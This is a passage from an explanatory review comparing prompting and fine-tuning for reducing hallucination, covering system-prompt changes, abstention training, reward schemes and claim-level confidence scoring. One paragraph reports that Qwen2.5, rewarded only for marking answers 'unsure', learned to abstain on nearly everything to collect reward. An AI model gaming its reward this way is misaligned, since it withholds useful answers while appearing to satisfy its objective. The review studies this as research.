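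This prediction rests on very little evidence so far. The experiment on Karpathy is a single case, and Ferrando and colleagues removed from their data the half-known names needed to test it. *Beyond Questions* has a middle tier of popularity, but none of the three models it tested was clearly less precise in that tier than in the others. That doesn't rule the prediction out, because the tiers are based on the number of Wikidata statements about a subject, which is a poor guide to which names a given model half knows.

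The mental health reviews only partly fit the prediction. GPT-4o has certainly learned the term "binge eating disorder", and it did worst on the narrow question of digital treatments, where it had fewer real studies to draw on. But narrowing the question in the same way did not increase fabrication for body dysmorphic disorder. Linardon and colleagues also did not examine GPT-4o's internal activity.

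### Anthropic's instruction on very obscure subjects

Anthropic once addressed obscure topics in the system prompts of its Claude apps, which it began publishing in August 2024. The first published set, dated 12 July 2024, covered Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Willison, 2024). According to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*, the Sonnet and Opus prompts dealt with hallucination on very obscure people, objects and topics.

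In Anthropic's *system prompts*, the prompt for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet defined a very obscure subject as one involving information "unlikely to be found more than once or twice on the internet". Claude was to end answers on such subjects by warning the user that, although it aims for accuracy, it "may hallucinate in response to questions like this". Under a separate instruction, Claude was to add a similar warning whenever it cited an article, paper or book.

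The instruction asked Claude to warn about possible errors, not to leave out doubtful claims. Claude could follow it by writing the full Varnholt biography, including the made-up medal, and adding a warning at the end. Factual precision would stay at 67%, and the reader would know that something might be wrong but not which claim to check. The instruction also applied according to how rare the information is online, not how confident the model is. Karpathy is well known, so a model might not have added the warning to the false claim about his paper, although the separate rule on citations would have called for one.

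The table shows how the instruction changed in later prompts.

| System prompt | Instruction on obscure or uncertain information |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | Warn at the end of answers on very obscure subjects, and whenever citing a work |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Warn about obscure subjects and very recent events; on niche topics, avoid citing particular works |
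| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | No instruction on very obscure subjects |
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July 2026 | No instruction on very obscure subjects; say so when not certain that something is true |
| Claude Opus 5, 9 November 2026 | The same, and no children's medicine doses from memory |

The prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet added an instruction to leave out specific works when a user asked about papers, books or articles on a niche topic. Claude was to share what it knew about the topic and explain that it could not provide specific works without a search tool or database. The model can follow this rule by recognising that the topic is niche, without judging each reference.

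Both instructions are missing from the prompt for Claude Opus 4. They are also missing from the Opus 5 prompts in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), a French page that reproduces the English text, and its Indonesian counterpart, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). The closest replacement is a sentence about uncertainty in general: "If not certain something it recalls is true and on-point, it says so". Claude is then supposed to suggest turning on web search. This applies to both famous and obscure subjects, but it still asks Claude to state its doubt and lets Claude keep the doubtful claim.

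By 30 October 2026, Anthropic had also added an omission rule for children's doses of over-the-counter medicine. When a user asks for a dose and Claude can't find the product's label through a search, it "doesn't give a number from memory" and refers the user to the label, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. Like the rule on niche references, this rule has Claude judge the kind of question instead of its own confidence.

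Anthropic doesn't explain in the prompts why it dropped the line about obscure subjects. Breunig (2025), in *comparing system prompts across claude versions*, argues that system prompts contain quick fixes for a model's bad habits, and that a fix becomes unnecessary once the next model's training corrects the habit. His example of a new fix is an instruction in Claude Sonnet 4's prompt not to open with flattery, such as calling a question good, great or fascinating. He links it to a recent problem with flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o. His explanation of why fixes disappear is plausible for the line about obscure subjects too, but this is an inference, and wider use of web search could also have made the warning less necessary.

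The line may also remain in prompts that Anthropic keeps private. For current models, Anthropic's *System prompts* states that the company publishes only one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. The published prompts also don't apply to Claude's API. Neither the old nor the new prompts come with figures on how much the instructions reduced fabrication or how often Claude followed them.

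### Where an instruction to omit could help most

Suppose a model makes 100 claims about each of three subjects, and an instruction removes 10% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. These assumed rates are similar to those of nine open models on 247 obscure questions.

| Subject | True and false claims before | True and false claims removed | Precision before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
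| Famous | 95 and 5 | 9.5 and 1 | 95% and 95.5% |
| Half-known | 50 and 50 | 5 and 10 | 50% and 52.9% |
| Wholly unknown | 10 and 90 | 1 and 18 | 10% and 11.1% |

On the famous subject, the instruction removes more than nine true claims for each false one. It removes the most false claims on the completely unknown subject, but almost all the remaining claims are still false, so "I don't know" would serve the reader better. Precision rises most on the half-known subject, where there are many false claims to remove and many true ones to keep.

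However, the rates probably differ across the three subjects. If the familiarity mechanism works as described, a model will often decline a question about a completely unknown person without being instructed to, so the instruction adds little. On a half-known subject, the familiar name has already weakened the tendency to decline, so the model has to rely on its confidence in each claim. Stated confidence in biographies separated true claims from false ones better than chance, but far from reliably. If the model removed true and false claims at the same rate, precision on the half-known subject would not improve. The mechanism therefore suggests that the instruction could help most on half-known subjects, but that the model has the least reliable basis there for deciding which claims to remove.

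The experiments address only parts of this question. The 247 questions covered obscure facts, with no famous ones for comparison. Linardon and colleagues compared topics but gave no instruction to omit, and the studies of internal activity changed the models' features, not the wording of a prompt. To answer the question directly, researchers would have to sort subjects by how much a particular model knows about them, then ask the same questions with and without the instruction.

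A blanket ban on a type of claim is easier to assess because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence. If GPT-4o had followed a rule against citing specific works in the mental health reviews, it would have left out 64 real references and 4 invented ones on depression, or 16 real references for each invented one. On binge eating disorder, it would have left out 43 real references and 17 invented ones, including 13 real and 11 invented in the review of digital treatments. A user who can check references may still want all of them, but for someone who can't, the ban makes much more sense on the narrow topic than on depression.

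## What training achieves that prompting does not

Training can make a model withhold many more of its false claims than an instruction usually does, and it can make a number in the prompt, such as "90% confident", affect the answer. But it also tends to remove more true claims, and a model trained to decline one kind of question may decline too many of another. Nearly all the controlled comparisons used open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence about the large commercial models of 2026.

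### The same instruction before and after training

The most direct comparison comes from *Factuality on Demand*, published in February 2026. It tested one instruction on Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. The researchers made the examples from the model's own biographies:

1. Mistral 7B wrote a biography with no instruction about accuracy.
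2. GPT-4 split it into atomic claims, and a program checked them against Wikipedia.
3. Mistral 7B judged whether each claim was true or false, and the probability it gave to "True" served as its confidence.
4. The researchers deleted the least confident claim, then the next, until the share of supported claims reached a target.
5. GPT-4 joined the remaining claims into a paragraph, keeping the original wording where it could.

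They did this for ten targets, from 10% to 100%. Biographies of 450 people yielded 3,302 training examples.

In the biography of Edda Varnholt, the fictional geologist, four of the six claims are true. To reach a precision target of 80%, the procedure only has to delete the medal (30% confidence), which leaves four true claims out of five. For a target of 90%, it next deletes her birth year (60%), which is correct, so precision falls to three out of four. It then deletes Göttingen (70%), and precision reaches 100%. A model trained on the result learns to leave out a true birth year along with two fabrications.

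The researchers trained the model on requests that each included an instruction such as "Output information that you deem 90% confident", followed by the biography cut to that target. They then had it write biographies of 183 other people. The table shows the share that met the target.

| Version | 80% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
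| Instruction, no fine-tuning | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Instruction after fine-tuning | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

The instruction alone made no detectable difference, since its results differ from the first row by only two or three biographies. Fine-tuning added about five biographies at the 80% target, which could also be due to chance. Its gains at 90% and 100% are unlikely to be due to chance.

Even so, the fine-tuned model missed its target more than three-quarters of the time. A user who wanted 80% would also have done better to ask for 100%. A biography with no errors meets all three targets, so asking for 100% gave at least a 23.6% chance of reaching 80%, compared with 18.7% when asking for 80%.

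The prompted and fine-tuned models had similar curves of accuracy against number of claims, and the fine-tuned model was clearly ahead only at high accuracy. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught the model to respond to the number more than it improved the trade-off between accuracy and detail.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to prompting. The phrase "information that you deem 90% confident" misuses "confident", so the untrained model had to guess what it meant, while the fine-tuned model had thousands of examples to learn it from. The phrase also describes confidence in each claim, while the test scored the share of correct claims in the whole biography. Clearer wording might have worked better, although percentages also had little effect on the newer gpt-oss models that Goren and colleagues tested.

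The paper states that the most capable models available don't reliably follow such instructions either, but it reports results only for Mistral 7B and lists larger models as future work.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

R-Tuning (2023) is an early and influential form of abstention training. Researchers ask a model questions with known answers, then train it to reply "I don't know" to the ones it got wrong and to give the correct answer to the rest.

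An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, tested how well this carries over to new questions. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both from 2024, on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank factual questions, then tested the models on trivia questions, questions from Google searches and science exam questions. The table shows the share of questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly.

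| Version | Pararel (used in training) | Trivia | Google searches | Science exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 68.4% | 37.1% | 65.3% |
| Prompt with sample refusals | 31.7% | 55.3% | 18.1% | 56.4% |
| R-Tuning | 40.5% | 26.3% | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| An and Xu's method | 59.4% | 61.7% | 21.7% | 52.4% |

After R-Tuning, the model lost more than half of its correct answers on each of the three new sets. Some of this loss would be worthwhile if the model had also stopped giving wrong answers, so An and Xu calculated a combined score from 0 to 100. This score is high only if a model both answers the questions it originally got right and declines those it originally got wrong.

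On Pararel, R-Tuning scored 79.0 with Llama 3, compared with 69.3 for the better of two prompts that invited the model to express doubt. On the three new sets, the better prompt scored higher than R-Tuning, by 55.0 to 49.5 on trivia, 53.0 to 43.5 on Google searches and 54.5 to 39.5 on science exams. It also scored higher on all three with Qwen2.5. This comparison favors prompting, because the better prompt varied by set and a user couldn't know in advance which to choose.

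An and Xu's own method transferred better. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce answers that score well. The model writes ten answers to a question and marks each one "sure" or "unsure", and a program groups answers with the same meaning. The model earns a reward for marking an answer "sure" if its group has at least five members, or "unsure" if it has fewer. It earns a separate reward for a correct answer.

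That separate reward was essential. Without it, Qwen2.5 learned to give answers it rarely repeated and mark them "unsure", which earned the full reward while abstaining on nearly everything. With it, Llama 3 trained by this method scored 70.8 on trivia, well above R-Tuning and both prompts. So not all abstention training transfers as poorly as R-Tuning, although An and Xu's model also lost some correct answers on every new set.

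*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) reports a worse outcome from applying R-Tuning to Gemma 3 4B, a small 2025 model, with questions about U.S. rivers. The model abstained on 63.7% of the questions where it should have, and only 56.7% of its abstentions were appropriate. Accuracy fell from 16.7% to 8.6%.

Several details make this a poor test of abstention training in general. Ackermann and Emanuilov ran each version once, and tested the original model on 7,839 questions but the trained one on 17,725. A version they trained only to recall facts also fell, to 8.5%, so abstention training may not have caused the loss. Both trained versions scored below the 20% the paper gives for random guessing, which suggests that something went wrong in training or scoring.

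The paper describes 56.7% as barely better than chance, but chance isn't 50% here. If 80% of the questions called for abstention, a model that abstained at random would be right to abstain 80% of the time. The scoring also counted an abstention as correct if the answer was missing from a database of river facts, whether or not Gemma knew it. The researchers were comparing abstention training with their own product, a system that checks each claim against that database.

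### Rewarding abstention

A reward scheme lets a developer decide how cautious a model should be. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount, *r*, for "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. Answering pays better than abstaining when 2*p* − 1 > *r*, which gives:

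**p > (1 + r)/2**

With *r* = 0.3, the model should answer only if it is more than 65% sure. With *r* = −0.25 the cutoff is 37.5%, and with *r* = −0.5 it is 25%, which a random guess among four options already reaches.

The researchers trained Qwen3 4B, a 2025 model, on about 8,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They prompted it to answer only if it was certain and otherwise choose "I Don't Know". The last column is calculated from the published figures.

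| Version | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no option to abstain | 67.5% | 32.5% | – | 68% |
| Original, with the option | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% | 71% |
| Trained, *r* = −0.25 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% | 64% |
| Trained, *r* = 0 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 67% |
| Trained, *r* = 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% | 82% |

Training with *r* = 0.3 cut errors by about two-thirds, while the prompt alone cut them by about one-sixth. Compared with the prompt, this training avoided 17 more errors per 100 questions but also lost 17 more correct answers. Someone who values a correct answer as much as an avoided error would gain nothing from it. It could be worthwhile for a medical tool, where an error may do far more harm than a missing answer.

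The smaller rewards did not improve on the prompt. At *r* = 0, the trained model made about as many errors and gave fewer correct answers. Jha and colleagues conclude that rewards between −0.25 and 0.3 consistently reduce errors, but the row for −0.25 shows slightly more errors than the original model made. They tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the drop from 27.3% to 10.3% is probably real.

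The right reward for abstaining also depends on the model, because a setting that makes one model careful can make another abstain on every question. Granite 3.3 2B, a smaller model, abstained on 7% of the questions at *r* = −0.25, 78% at *r* = 0 and 100% at *r* = 0.3. This is probably because it initially got only 46.8% right, so answering everything earned an average of −0.06 points, while always abstaining at *r* = 0.3 earned 0.3. Qwen3 4B earned an average of 0.35 by answering everything, so always abstaining would have lowered its reward.

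Reinforcement learning can't reward a behavior the model never produces. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never answered "I don't know" before training. Training with *r* = −0.25 raised its accuracy from 46% to 66%, but it still never abstained.

The researchers first trained the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the model abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. The version that never abstained got 66% right and 34% wrong, so the extra training step avoided 8 errors per 100 problems but lost 31 correct answers.

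### Using confidence instead of correct answers

R-Tuning requires questions with known answers. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (August 2026), Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi replaced those answers with the model's own confidence. They ranked the questions by the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer to each, then trained the model to say "I'm not sure" to the lowest-ranked questions and to repeat its own answer to the others.

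They tried this on six Llama and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, training on 700 questions and testing on another 700 about different subjects. They found no statistically detectable difference between this method and training with correct answers when the models answered a similar share of questions. They note that this doesn't prove the methods are equally good.

Both methods made the models decline most questions. The table shows approximate counts for three models, calculated from the published rates, assuming the original models answered all 700 questions.

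| Model | Right answers before and after | Wrong answers before and after | Share answered after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 205 and 82 | 495 and 51 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 389 and 222 | 311 and 44 | 38% |
| Qwen3 4B | 238 and 51 | 462 and 12 | 9% |

Llama 3.1 8B avoided about 1.6 errors for each correct answer it lost. Qwen3 4B avoided nearly all its errors but also withheld almost four in five of its correct answers. A developer can choose a looser threshold, which keeps more correct answers and more errors.

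The method can't catch errors that the model makes with high confidence. The training examples then include these wrong answers, so the method reinforces the model's fabrications. Asaria and colleagues report that such errors made up 36% of all the questions. That figure must come from a looser threshold than the one used in the table, since no model in the table answered more than 38% of the questions.

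Llama 3.1 8B also did poorly on rare names, with 89% of its answers wrong for the least popular quarter of subjects, compared with 32% for the most popular quarter. Training can get the model to decline more of these questions, but it doesn't teach it the missing facts.

The study did not test an untrained model with an instruction to abstain, so it compares two kinds of training without showing how much either adds to a prompt. A program could also apply the confidence threshold to an untrained model's answers, as the researchers acknowledge, but fine-tuning removes the need for one.

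### Training a model to hedge within a long answer

In a long answer, a model needs to express doubt about particular claims. In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to do this. GPT-4o split the models' answers into claims, checked them, and rewrote some of the false ones as admissions of doubt. For Varnholt, the claim naming an invented university would become "I am not sure where she studied".

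The models first trained on these answers, then on ranked versions of the same answer. The original ranked below a version that expressed doubt about false claims and above one that expressed doubt about true claims. This taught the models to hedge, but not on what they knew.

Yang and colleagues compared the result with several prompts. One asked the model to express uncertainty about any claim it wasn't sure of. Another added ten examples, each with a confident answer and a hedged one. The table shows the results for biographies. Hedged claims count as neither right nor wrong. Some counts of right claims are calculated from the published precision and number of wrong claims.

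| Model and method | Right claims | Wrong claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 17.7 | 27.9 | 38.8% |
| Mistral 7B, plain prompt | 17.2 | 22.3 | 43.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trained | 12.3 | 6.5 | 65.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 22.0 | 20.4 | 51.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, plain prompt | 17.4 | 14.9 | 53.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, prompt with ten paired examples | 15.2 | 9.9 | 60.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 12.1 | 4.8 | 71.4% |

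Training removed about three-quarters of the wrong claims in both models, far more than the plain prompt did. It also removed 31% of Mistral's right claims and 45% of Llama's.

The plain prompt did surprisingly well with Mistral, where it removed a fifth of the wrong claims and hardly any right ones. With Llama, it removed 27% of the wrong claims and 21% of the right ones. The prompt with examples improved Llama's precision by a little under half as much as training did, but produced only a small gain for Mistral (40.3%), where it did worse than the plain prompt.

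On LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics where the models were already fairly accurate, Mistral made fewer wrong claims per answer with prompting (1.85) than with training (2.09). But the prompted answers also had far fewer correct claims, about 14 each (calculated from the published figures), compared with 21.8 after training and 28.4 in the original answers. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on whether a reader wants fewer errors or a fuller answer.

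Training also made the hedges more useful. Prompted models tended to write vague disclaimers, such as that they had no detailed information about someone's early life. Trained models more often named the missing fact, such as a date of birth. To test whether the hedges were justified, the researchers turned each hedged claim into a short question and asked the model to answer it. By this test, 71% to 81% of the hedges in the trained models' biographies were justified, but only about half were on LongFact. In the other cases, the model often hedged on something it could have answered correctly.

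### Scoring every claim

Liu and Wang's CURE, from April 2026, trains a model to list its claims with a confidence for each before it writes the final answer. A program can then remove the claims below a chosen threshold. The developers applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, in stages:

1. The model learned the format from sample answers.
2. It learned, through reinforcement learning, to make claims that were relevant and possible to check.
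3. It trained on pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidence values, and learned to prefer the values that matched the facts.
4. It learned to make more correct claims, through a reward that left its confidence values alone.

In the last stage, the model loses 0.6 points for each claim it makes and earns 1 point if the claim is correct. If its chance of being right is *p*, including the claim changes its expected score by *p* − 0.6, so a claim is worth including only when *p* is above 60%. Including Varnholt's birthplace, which the model has an 80% chance of getting right, would add 0.2 points on average, while including the medal, at 30%, would subtract 0.3.

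Factual precision rose from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies and from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact. Most of the gain on biographies came in the third stage, which raised precision from 49.2% to 64.7%. Learning to report confidence accurately seems to have helped the model write more accurate claims, even before it was rewarded for correct ones.

Liu and Wang also tried to train confidence and correctness together. The model assigned more than 90% confidence to about 95% of its claims, whether they were right or wrong. As its claims became more accurate, high confidence was appropriate more often, and the reward provided little incentive to pick out the claims that were still wrong.

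CURE improved the model's ability to separate true claims from false ones on two sets of general questions, where AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.67 and from 0.59 to 0.67. On biographies, AUROC fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.68. A third of the claims in the trained model's biographies still lacked support. When the researchers applied CURE to Qwen3 4B, precision on biographies was only 24.6% after training, which fits the idea that a small model lacks many of the facts. They didn't compare CURE with just instructing the original model to leave out doubtful claims.

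### Training against padding

The most direct way to train against padding is to subtract a small amount from the reward for every token. Suppose a reward model tends to score an answer 0.2 points higher when it is 50 words longer. A penalty of 0.004 points per word cancels that advantage, and a ten-word sentence then has to raise the score by more than 0.04 points to increase the reward after the penalty. This counters the preference for length that Singhal and colleagues measured in reward models.

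A penalty per token has the same weakness as a word limit, because it penalises a compliment and a birth date equally if they are the same length. Which one the model learns to cut depends on how the reward model scores them. If the reward model scores flattery highly, the birth date may go first. A length penalty therefore works best with a reward that is higher for useful information. None of the experiments in this section trained a model with a penalty per token, so they can't show how much padding one would remove.

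CURE's deduction for each claim comes closest. It discourages the model from making many doubtful claims, but not from padding an answer with facts. "Lübeck is a German city" is almost certain to be right, so it earns nearly 0.4 points while telling the reader little about Varnholt. Liu and Wang found that a model could raise its reward with correct but irrelevant claims, so they added a relevance check and gave the whole answer −1 if it failed. A deduction of 1 point per claim, which cancels the reward for a correct one, made the model too conservative and reduced the number of facts it recalled.

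Training against fabrication can shorten answers as a side effect. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Mistral 7B's biographies shrank from about 401 to 256 tokens. Answers on LongFact stayed at about 280 tokens even though they contained fewer claims, both right and wrong, partly because admissions of doubt took up space.

Admissions of doubt can themselves become padding. Human raters found the trained model most helpful when about 20% of the claims in its training examples expressed doubt. At 60%, both helpfulness and fluency declined.

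### What developers report about their own models

Developers rarely isolate the effect of post-training in the hallucination rates they publish. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 65% fewer wrong answers than the older o4-mini but only 8% fewer right ones. This change was far more selective than the one the instruction to abstain produced in the nine open models. However, the two OpenAI models may also differ in knowledge and reasoning, so the comparison is only suggestive.

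Abstention rates have also both risen and fallen across models. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that o1-mini and o1-preview, early reasoning models from 2024, declined questions more often than GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The company suggested that reasoning might help a model identify questions it can't answer correctly. Yet o4-mini, a later reasoning model, almost never abstained, while its successor abstained on about half of the questions. Reasoning alone doesn't explain this pattern, and developers' choices in post-training are a plausible cause.

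In late 2026, OpenAI claimed that the hallucination rate of GPT-6 Astra had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2% (The Next Web, 2026). The meaning of such a rate depends on what the developer counts and whether the model can search the web. If 4.2% of claims were false and each answer had 20 independent claims, about 58% of answers would contain at least one false claim. The model would be far more reliable if 4.2% were instead the share of whole answers that contained an error.

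OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states, in a note of 9 September on its alignment tests, that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. By the same reasoning, a low hallucination rate on one set of questions doesn't establish a low rate on others.

Scores for other recent models have similar limits. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. This figure doesn't show how many of the other 29.8% were false answers and how many were abstentions. The model also gave wrong answers to 12.1% of difficult multilingual questions drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. That was the lowest rate among the models compared, but it could come from wider knowledge,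 more frequent abstention or both.

### Where prompts keep an advantage

Changing a prompt takes almost no effort, and a user can undo the change at once. Jha and colleagues ran each training job for about 24 hours on data-centre processors, and CURE needed a separate 70-billion-parameter model to correct the confidence values in its examples. Most users of commercial models can't change the weights at all, so an instruction is the only one of these methods they can use.

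Training data made for one model may also work less well for another. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on answers from Mistral 7B. After the first stage, its precision on biographies was 46.8%, compared with 51.9% for the original Llama and 58.5% after training on its own answers. The second stage raised precision to 69.2%, close to the 71.4% it reached with its own data. Models may differ in which facts they get right, so a developer who replaces a model may have to collect new examples and repeat the training.

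An instruction can also change with each request. Someone might want only well-supported facts about a medicine, but every possible lead on a forgotten geologist. Training with a fixed reward gives the model the same level of caution for both. In the scheme by Jha and colleagues, lowering the cutoff from 65% to 50% requires retraining the model with a different reward.

Developers can combine training and prompting by training a model to follow an adjustable setting. *Factuality on Demand* did this with a percentage in the prompt, with limited success. CURE instead puts the setting in a program that removes claims when the model's confidence in them is below a threshold, which can be changed for each request without retraining. It also prints the model's confidence beside each remaining claim, so a reader can see which ones to check first.
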